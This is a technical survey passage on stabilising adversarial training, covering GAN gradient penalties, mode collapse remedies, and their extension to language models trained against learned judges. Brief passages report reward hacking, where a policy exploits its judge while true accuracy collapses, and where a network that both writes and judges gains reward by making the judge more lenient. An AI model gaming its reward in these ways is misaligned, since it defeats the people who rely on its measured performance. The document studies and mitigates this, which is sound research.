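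WGAN-GP, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the original WGAN's weight clipping with the penalty

(γ/2) E[(‖∇ₓD(x)‖ − 1)²]

at random points on straight lines between real and generated samples. This penalty pulls the slope towards 1, whereas R1 and R2 pull it towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN the equilibrium slope is zero, so the penalty pushes the discriminator away from equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, each discriminator step changes the slope by about hγ, so the players cannot settle.

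Adding independent Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples, known as instance noise, gives the discriminator curvature without a penalty. With the original GAN loss, noise with a standard deviation of √2 or more removes the rotation in the Dirac-GAN. R1 has a similar effect without sampling noise. Roth and colleagues showed that R1 approximates blurring the real data with noise of variance γ, up to a weighting and an error term.

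Mescheder and colleagues summarise which methods converge locally. The middle column applies when both distributions have a density over the whole space. The last column also covers distributions that lie on lower-dimensional surfaces, as photographs probably do.

| Method | Distributions with a density | General case |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | No |
| WGAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
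| DRAGAN, another penalty with a nonzero target slope | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Roth and colleagues' weighted penalty | Yes | Yes |
| R1 or R2 alone | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that convergence can fail. For the last column, the Dirac-GAN is an example of this failure. The results for WGAN and WGAN-GP assume a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step.

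WGAN-GP nevertheless worked well in practice, including in Mescheder and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10. They offer two explanations. Training may circle so close to the equilibrium that the pictures are good anyway, or it may find what they call an energy solution, in which the discriminator's score forms a valley around the real data. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, if the discriminator is ψ₁x² + ψ₂x with positive ψ₁, and a high score marks a sample as generated, the generator moves back towards the data whenever it leaves. When they trained small networks on points from a circle, WGAN-GP did find such a solution, while R1 and R2 produced a discriminator that was flat around the data. This supports the second explanation, although a two-dimensional circle is far simpler than photographs. On ImageNet, R1 got a higher inception score than WGAN-GP.

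### Spectral normalisation and the comparisons of 2018 and 2019

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) restricted the discriminator through its weights instead of its loss. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, the normalised factors are 1 and about 0.17. After normalisation, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Common activations such as ReLU cannot increase it either, so the slope of the whole network is at most 1.

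The method estimates the singular value by power iteration. It keeps a vector for each layer, multiplies it by the weight matrix and its transpose, and rescales it. Because the weights change so little between updates, one round per update is enough, so the method needs much less computation than a gradient penalty. It limits the discriminator's slope but doesn't push it towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN, whose discriminator is a single weight, normalisation would fix the slope at 1 or −1 and so exclude the equilibrium, where the slope is zero. Deeper networks can still become flat under normalisation.

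*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018), a large comparison of GAN losses, found that most reached similar scores after enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the non-saturating loss. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019) recommended the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation as a default, adding a gradient penalty if the compute budget allowed. Both studies used convolutional networks and predate the losses and transformers of recent GANs, so their rankings may no longer hold. They are still a useful warning that a new loss can appear better simply because its inventors tuned it more.

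### R3GAN: a paired loss with both penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined R1 and R2 with a loss that compares samples in pairs. Let a high score now mark a sample as real, and let Δ = D(x) − D(G(z)) be the lead of a real sample over a generated one. In the relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, the discriminator minimises

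E[log(1 + e^(−Δ))]

and the generator maximises it. The discriminator's loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for language-model judges. In practice, the generator often minimises the non-saturating form, log(1 + e^Δ), instead.

The ordinary GAN loss scores real and generated samples separately, so a single boundary can divide them. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its samples just across that boundary, even if they land near only a few kinds of real data. A paired loss compares each generated sample with every real sample, which in effect keeps a boundary near each real one. Sun and colleagues proved in 2020 that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the paired loss has none that correspond to missing modes.

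Gradient steps may still fail to reach the good solution. In the Dirac-GAN, the paired loss differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues proved that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence under nearly the same assumptions as the earlier theorem. The discriminator's equilibrium score can now be any constant, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

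They tested the parts separately on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds of image. They used a trained digit classifier to count how many kinds the generator produced. The KL divergence measures how far the frequencies of these kinds were from uniform, and lower is better.

| Loss | Kinds produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
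| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |
| Ordinary, R1 only | Diverged | Diverged |

The second penalty, R2, kept training stable, and the pairing restored the missing kinds of sample. With R1 alone, the discriminator's slope at generated samples exploded, and no γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. R1 has little influence on that slope early in training, because the generated samples are still far from the real data. R1 alone had worked for Mescheder and colleagues, and in a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that Huang and colleagues trained on faces, so the need for R2 depends on the data and the network.

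The full model, R3GAN, also has a new convolutional architecture. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 on 256-pixel faces. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Modernising the networks then brought it to 7.05, so most of the measured gain came from the architecture. They argue that the stable loss made those changes possible, but they did not train the final architecture on faces with the old loss to check.

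After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN did better than many diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many passes through a network. The table compares its FID with the best results that Huang and colleagues list for other GANs and for diffusion models. It leaves out GANs whose discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet, because such a network can lower FID without making the pictures look better.

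| Images | R3GAN, one pass | Best other GAN | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200 passes) |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 (79 passes) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 (35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 12.3 | 2.87 (1,000 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 (79 passes) |

On StackedMNIST, the final model produced all 1,000 modes with a KL divergence of 0.029, while WGAN-GP produced 959 with a KL divergence of 0.73. Huang and colleagues did not test larger ImageNet images, text-to-image generation or transformers.

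### Adversarial losses in image and video models in 2026

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models have replaced GANs trained from scratch as the main way to generate images and video, partly because they are easier to train and scale. However, they need many passes through the network to generate a sample, and adversarial training is now used to reduce that number. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a series of video methods that apply an adversarial loss to a pretrained diffusion model so that it needs only one or a few passes.

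In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and a discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each. Standard software for such large transformers did not support the double backpropagation that R1 requires, so they used an approximation. They added a little Gaussian noise to each real sample and penalised the squared change in the discriminator's score. When the noise is small, the average squared change is approximately the squared slope times the noise variance.

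Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss soon fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured images. With it, the model generated two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in a single pass. For still images, human raters preferred its visual fidelity to that of the original 25-pass model by 37 percentage points, but rated its object structure 13 points worse. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses a similar design to restore damaged or low-resolution video in one pass.

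An adversarial loss can also improve a model that still generates pictures in many passes. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training SiT, a flow-matching model, with a discriminator. Its FID on 256-pixel ImageNet pictures fell from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, and from 2.06 to 1.53 with guidance, which steers each picture more strongly towards its label. On a second model, the FID with guidance fell only from 1.86 to 1.80.

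Research on training GANs from scratch has also revived. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used R3GAN's loss with approximated penalties and reached an FID of 2.18 on 256-pixel ImageNet, generating each image in one pass. Larger models diverged at the learning rate that suited smaller ones, so the researchers reduced the rate in proportion to the network's width. They also trained the discriminator to match features from a pretrained vision model, so the penalties were not the only source of stability.

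These penalties failed to stabilise a standard transformer that Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained in *Adversarial Flow Models*. Using the paired loss with R1 and R2, it diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, and its FID was above 170 after 20 epochs. They attribute this to the generator drifting among the infinitely many ways it can match noise inputs to pictures. They added a loss based on the squared distance between the generator's input and output, which favours one particular matching. With suitable weights for this loss and the penalties, the FID after 20 epochs was about 54, and a larger model eventually reached 2.38 in one pass. Optimistic steps and separate learning rates did not help in their experiments, but an EMA of the generator greatly improved the results.

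A 112-layer version of that model reached an FID of 1.94. The best many-pass model in the comparison reached 1.12 but needed 500 passes per picture. One-pass adversarial models therefore come close to the best results on this benchmark with a small fraction of the computation per picture.

### Choosing a penalty and its strength

For a new GAN, R1 and R2 together are the safest starting point, preferably with the paired loss. Both should apply at every discriminator step. When Huang and colleagues applied them only once every eight batches, FID worsened slightly on faces and CIFAR-10, and training failed completely on StackedMNIST. Batch normalisation doesn't fit with these penalties because it makes each score depend on the other samples in the batch. For large transformers, the noise-based approximation avoids double backpropagation, and Lin, Yang and colleagues computed it on only a quarter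 of each batch without losing quality.

No single penalty weight γ suits every dataset. Huang and colleagues started with a high γ, because real and generated samples are far apart at first, and lowered it tenfold early in training, from 0.05 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, from 1 to 0.1 on 64-pixel ImageNet, and from 150 to 15 on 256-pixel faces. A search should therefore begin by varying γ in factors of ten. Weights from different papers are not directly comparable, because some formulas omit the factor ½ or do not divide by the noise variance.

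The clearest signs that the penalty is too weak are that the discriminator's loss falls towards zero and its slope explodes at generated samples. It helps to record the average squared slope separately for real and generated samples. In Huang and colleagues' stable runs, the two averages stayed about equal even early in training. If only the slope at generated samples grows, R2 is missing or too weak.

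Too strong a penalty is harder to notice because training looks stable. As in the game xy with γ = 10, the discriminator stays nearly flat, real and generated samples get similar scores, and the generator improves very slowly. Similar scores can also mean that training has succeeded, so one has to look at the samples to tell the difference. If they are still poor, a short run with γ ten times lower is a useful test. The original penalty was probably too strong if the samples improve faster in this run and the slope at generated samples stays bounded.

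## Keeping the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs

Stable training does not guarantee varied samples. With the ordinary loss and both gradient penalties, Huang and colleagues' GAN did not diverge on StackedMNIST, but it missed 307 of the 1,000 kinds of image. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed the best-known remedies and tested them on small networks with older losses. Their results are therefore mainly of historical interest now, but the causes they identified can still arise in any adversarial training.

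### Collapse, hopping and rotation

A mode is a group of similar data, such as all pictures of the digit 7. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that complete mode collapse, where the generator produces the same output for every random input, is rare. Partial collapse, where it may produce many images with the same colours or different views of the same dog, is common. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) adds that a generator can reach every mode and still lose variety within each, for example by drawing all ten digits but always the same 7. The remedies from 2016 to 2018 mostly target missing modes.

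In mode hopping, the generator covers only a few modes at a time, and which ones it covers changes during training. Correcting the rotation can stop the hopping, as SGA did on the grid of 16 clusters. But a collapsed generator can also stay on the same few modes, with no rotation to correct.

Suppose half of the real data lie in a cluster A and half in a distant cluster B. The generator puts a share q of its samples in A and the rest in B, and reproduces the shape of each cluster exactly. The best discriminator then outputs

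D(A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + q),  D(B) = 0.5 / (1.5 − q)

If q = 1, the discriminator's scores are ⅓ in A and 1 in B. But the score is the same throughout A, so its gradient is zero at every generated sample. No sample moves, and training stalls with half of the data missing. If the score instead slopes upwards from A to B, all the samples move to B together. The discriminator then lowers its score in B, and the samples may later move back to A.

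Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, cite a demonstration that separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator can make a GAN converge to a collapsed equilibrium. Losses that have levelled off and a small gradient norm therefore do not rule out collapse.

### Training against a fixed discriminator

The GAN objective is a min-max problem in which the discriminator responds to the generator. In the reverse order, max-min, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that simultaneous gradient steps favour neither order but often behave like max-min.

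With the discriminator fixed, the generator's loss in the two-cluster example is

q log(1 − D(A)) + (1 − q) log(1 − D(B))

This loss is linear in q, so unless the two scores are equal, it is lowest when all samples are in one cluster. At q = 0.6, the best discriminator gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.56. If the discriminator stayed fixed, moving every sample to B would lower the generator's loss from −0.688 to −0.811. Once the discriminator adjusts, the loss rises to −0.405. An even split would have given −0.693 after the discriminator adjusted.

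Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe each ordinary generator step as a partial collapse towards the point with the highest score. Their remedy, unrolling, includes the discriminator's response in the generator's loss:

1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for K steps against the current generator.
2. Compute the generator's loss against the trained copy.
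3. Backpropagate through all K steps, so that the gradient includes the effect of the generator's change on the copy's training.
4. Update the generator, discard the copy, and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

The gradient through the K steps approximates the response term in a Stackelberg leader's gradient, which ordinary training omits. Unrolling also gives the generator a better-trained opponent, and Metz and colleagues tested the two effects separately on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters. With one generator step per discriminator step, the response term made no visible difference. It helped when the discriminator lagged behind. With five generator steps per discriminator step, training needed five unrolling steps to become stable with the term and ten without it.

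On the same ring, an ordinary GAN covered one cluster at a time and kept moving between them, while a GAN with ten unrolling steps soon covered all eight. For StackedMNIST, Metz and colleagues used small discriminators because GANs with networks of reasonable size produced all 1,000 kinds of image without unrolling. The table gives the average number of kinds produced.

| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
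|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling therefore mainly made up for a weak discriminator, so enlarging the discriminator may be simpler. The computation per generator update also grows in proportion to K, the number of unrolled discriminator steps.

### When the discriminator forgets old samples

Once the generator has left cluster A, all the generated samples used to train the discriminator come from B. The discriminator may then lose the ability to recognise generated samples in A, which lets the generator return there. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while training on something new.

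Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, saved sets of generated digits at intervals during a GAN's training. They then trained one new discriminator on the sets in order, and its accuracy on the previous set fell sharply every time. This test probably exaggerates how much a GAN's discriminator forgets, because they trained to convergence on each set, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes only a few steps before the generator changes. Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked the discriminator's scores for fixed old samples during actual GAN training. The scores varied almost at random in an ordinary GAN but stayed below ½ in a GAN with a gradient penalty.

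A replay buffer addresses forgetting by storing old generated samples. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, used one to train a network that makes computer-rendered eyes look real. Half of the generated images in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from the buffer. After each step, new images replaced randomly chosen old ones in the buffer.

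In the two-cluster example, suppose the generator has moved entirely to B, while the buffer holds equal numbers of samples from A and B. A quarter of the generated samples in each batch lie in A. The best discriminator scores A at 0.67 and B at 0.4, compared with 1 and 0.33 without the buffer, so the generator gains less by moving back to A.

Shrivastava and colleagues used the refined images to train a model that estimates gaze direction. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. The buffer also prevented severe artefacts around the corners of the eyes. The researchers did not measure how varied the refined images were.

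Thanh-Tung and Tran tested how old generated samples affect convergence in the Dirac-GAN. They gave the discriminator a hidden layer so that its score could peak at the real data. When they trained the discriminator with only the current generated sample, its score sloped in one direction everywhere and the players oscillated. When they added one old sample from the other side of the real data, the score peaked at the real data and only small fluctuations remained. They warn that in high dimensions a buffer would need far too many samples to represent the old distributions fully.

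Training a generator against several past discriminators at once worked less well. Metz and colleagues found that this did not visibly improve stability, and that using older discriminators made training diverge. They suggest that the generator exploited regions where the old discriminators had never been trained.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposes historical averaging, which adds to each player's loss the squared distance between its parameters and their average over training so far. The method needs no stored samples. In the two-player game with objective xy, the average over a closed orbit lies near the equilibrium, so the penalty pulls the players towards it.

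Liang and colleagues used a version that gradually discounts old weights, and applied it only to the discriminator. On a ring of eight clusters, it raised the average inception score over ten runs from 2.8 to 7.3, where real data score about 7.9. However, a simple penalty on the size of the weights already gave 6.0, so a large part of the gain may not depend on memory. Their preferred method, elastic weight consolidation, reached 7.7. It most strongly protects the weights that mattered most for recognising earlier samples. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID of a DCGAN from 41.4 to 34.8, but only from 27.2 to 25.5 when the DCGAN also used spectral normalisation. Memory may therefore add less when the discriminator is already constrained.

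Collapse can also happen without forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed a mild case in which the discriminator's score had a narrow peak at each training image and was almost flat elsewhere, so most generated samples got very little gradient. A gradient penalty ten times as strong produced wider peaks and more varied samples.

### Scoring samples one at a time

An ordinary discriminator scores each sample separately, so it can't detect when the generator produces convincing samples of one kind but none of another. Salimans and colleagues point out that its gradients also tend to push similar samples in the same direction, so nothing drives them apart. Language models can similarly settle on a few solutions when every correct answer earns the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counters this by replaying earlier successes.

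Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination, which tells the discriminator how close each sample is to the others in its batch. A learned projection turns the features of sample i into several vectors M(i, b), numbered by b. For each b, the discriminator receives the sum

o(i, b) = Σⱼ exp(−‖M(i, b) − M(j, b)‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The sum is large if many samples in the batch are close to sample i. The discriminator can then give lower scores to near-copies, and the gradient through these distances can push them apart.

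Removing this layer from the CIFAR-10 model reduced the inception score more than removing the class labels did, and historical averaging did not make up for the loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* advises copying the layer's original code because small changes to its definition make it much less effective.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) introduced packing, a simpler way to expose missing variety. The discriminator receives m samples joined together, either all real or all generated, and gives them a single score. Only its input layer has to grow. In the two-cluster example, two real samples both fall in A a quarter of the time, while two samples from a generator that has collapsed onto A always do. The best discriminator therefore scores a pair from A at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, compared with ⅓ for a single sample from A.

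Packing also penalises missing modes more heavily than a mild imbalance between modes. Suppose the data have ten equally common modes. One generator leaves out two modes and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces five modes 14 per cent of the time each and the other five 6 per cent each. For single samples, both generators have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.2 between generator and data. For pairs, the distance is 0.36 for the generator that leaves out modes and 0.24 for the imbalanced one.

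The table gives the average number of modes found over ten runs.

| Method | Ring (8 modes) | Grid (25 modes) | StackedMNIST (1,000 modes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 25 |
| Packing, two samples | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 |
| Packing, four samples | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 |

The size of the discriminator had little effect on the grid results, so the extra input weights probably do not explain the gain. With the quarter-size discriminator from the unrolling tests, packing four samples produced 667 kinds of image, against 327 for ten unrolling steps. The comparison is rough, because Lin, Khetan and colleagues copied the unrolling figures from Metz and colleagues, and an ordinary GAN produced 79 kinds in their own tests but 31 in Metz's.

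### Measuring variety

A GAN can score almost perfectly on sample quality while missing modes. On the ring, 98.2 per cent of the ordinary GAN's samples lay within three standard deviations of a cluster centre, compared with 98.9 per cent for real data, but the GAN missed almost two of the eight clusters on average. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains that a model can easily produce realistic samples by using all its capacity on a few modes.

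A viewer cannot notice missing modes by looking at samples if there are more modes than pictures on the screen. Metz and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 samples looked equally good with and without unrolling. They then searched each generator's random inputs for those whose outputs best matched given training images. The GAN with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61 per cent of the images, and the ordinary GAN for less than 1 per cent.

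The inception score includes variety, but only between classes. Its formula is

exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

where p(y|x) is the classifier's label distribution for image x and p(y) is the average over all generated images. With ten classes, a generator that repeats one perfect image per class gets the maximum score of 10. FID responds to missing modes, but Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, note that a single number cannot separate them from poor image quality.

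Modes can be counted only if they are known, as on synthetic clusters or StackedMNIST. The count also does not reflect imbalance between modes, because one sample is enough for a mode to count. Reporting the KL divergence between the generated and real mode frequencies corrects this.

For other data, *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the share of generated images that are realistic and recall as the share of the real data's range that the generator covers. To estimate recall, one draws a sphere around each generated image in a classifier's feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, and counts the real images that fall inside any sphere. Precision reverses the roles. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists results for 256-pixel ImageNet:

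| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model | 0.83 | 0.57 |

BigGAN-deep has the highest precision but only about half the recall of the others. A few outlying generated images can inflate recall because their spheres are large. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a later pair of measures, density and coverage, which their inventors found more reliable. Coverage uses spheres around real images instead, which reduces the effect of generated outliers.

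Pairwise distances between images can be used to check for collapse without labels or a classifier. Metz and colleagues compared the distances between random pairs of generated images with those between random pairs of real ones. The distances were too short for the ordinary GAN, and unrolling brought their distribution closer to that of the real images. Pixel noise can also lengthen these distances, so this check should be used alongside a measure of quality.

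Lin, Khetan and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in batches of 1,024 generated faces. At one discriminator size, the ordinary GAN produced a near-duplicate in 86 per cent of batches, while the GAN that packed two samples produced none in 20 batches. By comparison, a generator that drew equally often from about 750,000 distinct faces would repeat one in half of such batches.

### What later GANs kept

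Minibatch discrimination survived in a simpler form. The face GAN that Karras and colleagues published in 2017 gives its discriminator one extra number, the average standard deviation of features across the batch, and StyleGAN2 kept this. Huang and colleagues removed it from R3GAN, which still produced all 1,000 StackedMNIST modes. CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another, uses a replay buffer of 50 images. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that CTGAN, which generates tabular data, uses packing and also oversamples rare categories. Unrolling did not become standard in large image GANs, probably because it adds computation.

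*One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training. Even with the paired loss and both R1 and R2, it helps to track recall alongside FID. If modes are missing, a larger discriminator is worth trying first, then packing two samples. A replay buffer suits runs where the generator keeps returning to modes or artefacts it had already left.

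## What changes when the players write text

Some, but not all, of the GAN remedies so far depend on being able to change a sample by a tiny amount. A pixel can become slightly brighter, and the discriminator's gradient shows how that would affect the discriminator's score. A language model picks whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list, so its text can't change by a tiny amount.

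### Gradients from sampled text

A language model's token probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, but a sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one. The judge's gradient therefore cannot pass back through the sample, so training uses the policy gradient instead.

One possible workaround is to use soft tokens, which are mixtures of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network). *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains a reasoning model on random mixtures of this kind. The mixtures vary smoothly with the model's weights, so a judge's gradient could pass through them. But real text contains no mixtures, so a judge could identify generated text just by detecting them.

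With ordinary tokens, suppose two players write texts y₁ and y₂, and L is the average of a reward R(y₁, y₂) that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. Let s₁ = ∇ log π₁(y₁) and s₂ = ∇ log π₂(y₂), each taken in the player's own weights. These vectors are known as score functions, although they have nothing to do with a judge's score. Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Policy Optimization*, derive the first and mixed derivatives:

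∇₁L = E[R s₁],  ∇₁₂L = E[R s₁s₂ᵀ]

SGA needs only the mixed derivative, because each player's own curvature is symmetric and drops out of A. With v = ∇₂L, player 1's correction is

∇₁₂L v = E[R (s₂ · v) s₁]

This is a policy gradient with R(s₂ · v) in place of the reward. It requires no second derivatives of either network. The factor s₂ · v is the rate at which the log-probability of y₂ changes as player 2's weights move along v, and two forward passes can estimate it. The method must store v, which is as large as player 2's weights, and compute it from a separate batch to avoid bias.

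Consensus optimization also needs each player's own curvature, and therefore second derivatives of the network. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates that one Hessian-vector product in a transformer takes about as much computation as three gradient evaluations.

Noise is the greater obstacle. Suppose each player writes 1,000 tokens, each either heads or tails, and has one parameter, the log-odds of heads. R is 1 if the players' first tokens match and −1 if they differ, and the other tokens have no effect. When both players choose heads half the time, the mixed derivative is ¼. The estimate from a single pair of texts has a standard deviation of about 250, because all the tokens contribute to s₁ and s₂. Averaging over a million pairs reduces this to ¼, which is as large as the derivative itself. Estimating the ordinary gradient to the same absolute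 accuracy takes about 4,000 pairs. Real rewards depend on more than one token, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge the high variance and reduce it with learned value estimates. In the game xy, their update equals the implicit step that the extragradient method approximates. Their update also converged in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where ordinary policy gradients diverged. They tested it only on small games.

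An optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. It needs no second derivatives, but it amplifies noise. If the batches are independent, this combination has five times the variance of a single gradient, although much of the added noise cancels over successive steps.

All these formulas assume separate players. *REAL* (2026) notes that the usual policy gradient is valid only if the reward does not depend on the policy's own weights. If one network both writes and judges, the full gradient has an extra term, E[∇R], which raises the reward by making the judge more lenient. Holding the judge fixed during the generator's step removes this term.

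### Second-order ideas tried on language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of SGA or two-player consensus optimization on language models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a related one-player method, which penalises the squared norm of the policy gradient. To avoid double backpropagation, it estimates the penalty's gradient by moving the weights slightly along the policy gradient, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the size of the move.

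In one run, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The model's gradient norm rose just as it began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this, and it did better than a KL penalty across several tasks. The method is designed to find flat optima, where the reward should be more accurate, so its success is not evidence that rotation was the problem.

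Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, come closer to correcting the game itself. They treat the policy as a Stackelberg leader and the reward model, which is a learned judge that developers retrain on the policy's answers, as the follower. Ordinary training leaves out the follower's response. They proved that this response is

dφ\*/dθ = E[I(y) (∇ log π(y))ᵀ]

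where θ and φ are the weights of the policy and the reward model, φ\* is the follower's best response, and I(y) is the influence of answer y on it. The missing term is therefore a policy gradient too, with an extra reward for answers that steer the reward model towards higher scores.

Computing I(y) exactly requires the inverse of the reward model's Hessian, which is infeasible to compute for large networks. Gauthier and colleagues replaced that inverse with the identity matrix and counted only an answer's effect on its own score. If the reward model overrates an answer, retraining on it should lower its score, so the correction makes the answer less attractive before the retraining happens.

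The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, which wrote eight answers per prompt and trained on the one with the best corrected score. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the corrected model won 63.2 per cent of non-tied comparisons against a model with standard training. But the corrected model used the simulated true preferences to choose answers, while the baseline did not. In a fairer comparison, a version that estimated the reward model's error from two successive checkpoints showed a small gain, winning 54.6 per cent, with 374 ties.

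### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means choosing updates for their effect on the opponent's learning. The best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. In the game xy, player 1 predicts that player 2 will move from y to y + hx and computes its own gradient with that value. If both players do this, the result is exactly an extragradient step.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) reject LOLA for language models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. That growth comes from forming the whole matrix of mixed derivatives, which can be avoided by computing only the matrix's products with vectors. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) raise an objection that is harder to answer: LOLA relies on noisy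 higher derivatives and requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule.

Garcia Segura and colleagues' own method, ShapeLLM, uses no higher derivatives. Two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model play a matrix game for five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, receives a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five episodes, so its total reward reflects how the opponent learned. In matching pennies, two ordinary learners oscillated around the equilibrium and earned close to zero on average. A shaper earned 0.99 per round and its opponent earned −0.99. In this game, shaping made one player highly exploitable rather than bringing both to equilibrium.

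Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaces LOLA's derivatives with products of advantages. If A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the two players' advantages in round t, player 1 weights its policy gradient by

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where γ discounts older rounds and β sets the strength. After rounds that went well for player 1, the second term favours actions that also help player 2. After bad rounds, it favours actions that hurt player 2.

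Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model earned 2.96 per round in self-play. Without the extra term, both players always defected and earned 1.0. Two of eight training runs still ended in selfish play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, diverged in a negotiation game. The method suits games in which both players can gain. In a zero-sum game, A²ₜ equals −A¹ₜ, so after a player has done well, the extra term would discourage that player's best moves.

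### Restraining a judge of text

R1 and R2 penalise the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. A judge of text also has a gradient with respect to token embeddings, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses during generation to choose tokens that should raise the reward. This gradient could be penalised too, but the case for doing so is weaker than in image GANs. Sampled text changes by whole tokens, never by a small step between two embeddings. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a good judge sometimes has to change its score sharply. A generator trained by policy gradient also responds to differences between the scores of whole answers, not to the judge's gradient at any one answer.

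The software limit that kept Lin and colleagues from using exact R1 was partly due to FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) removed this particular limit. For one attention layer on an 80-gigabyte GPU, it handled 262,144 tokens, while generic automatic differentiation ran out of memory at 8,192. The noise-based approximation that Lin and colleagues used could also work on embeddings, without double backpropagation.

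Weight decay, which penalises the size of the judge's weights, is simpler. In the Dirac-GAN it is identical to R1, because the slope is the weight ψ itself. If a text judge's score is a weighted sum of features, decaying those weights limits how far apart two answers' scores can be. Published tests of weight decay as a stabiliser for text judges are hard to find.

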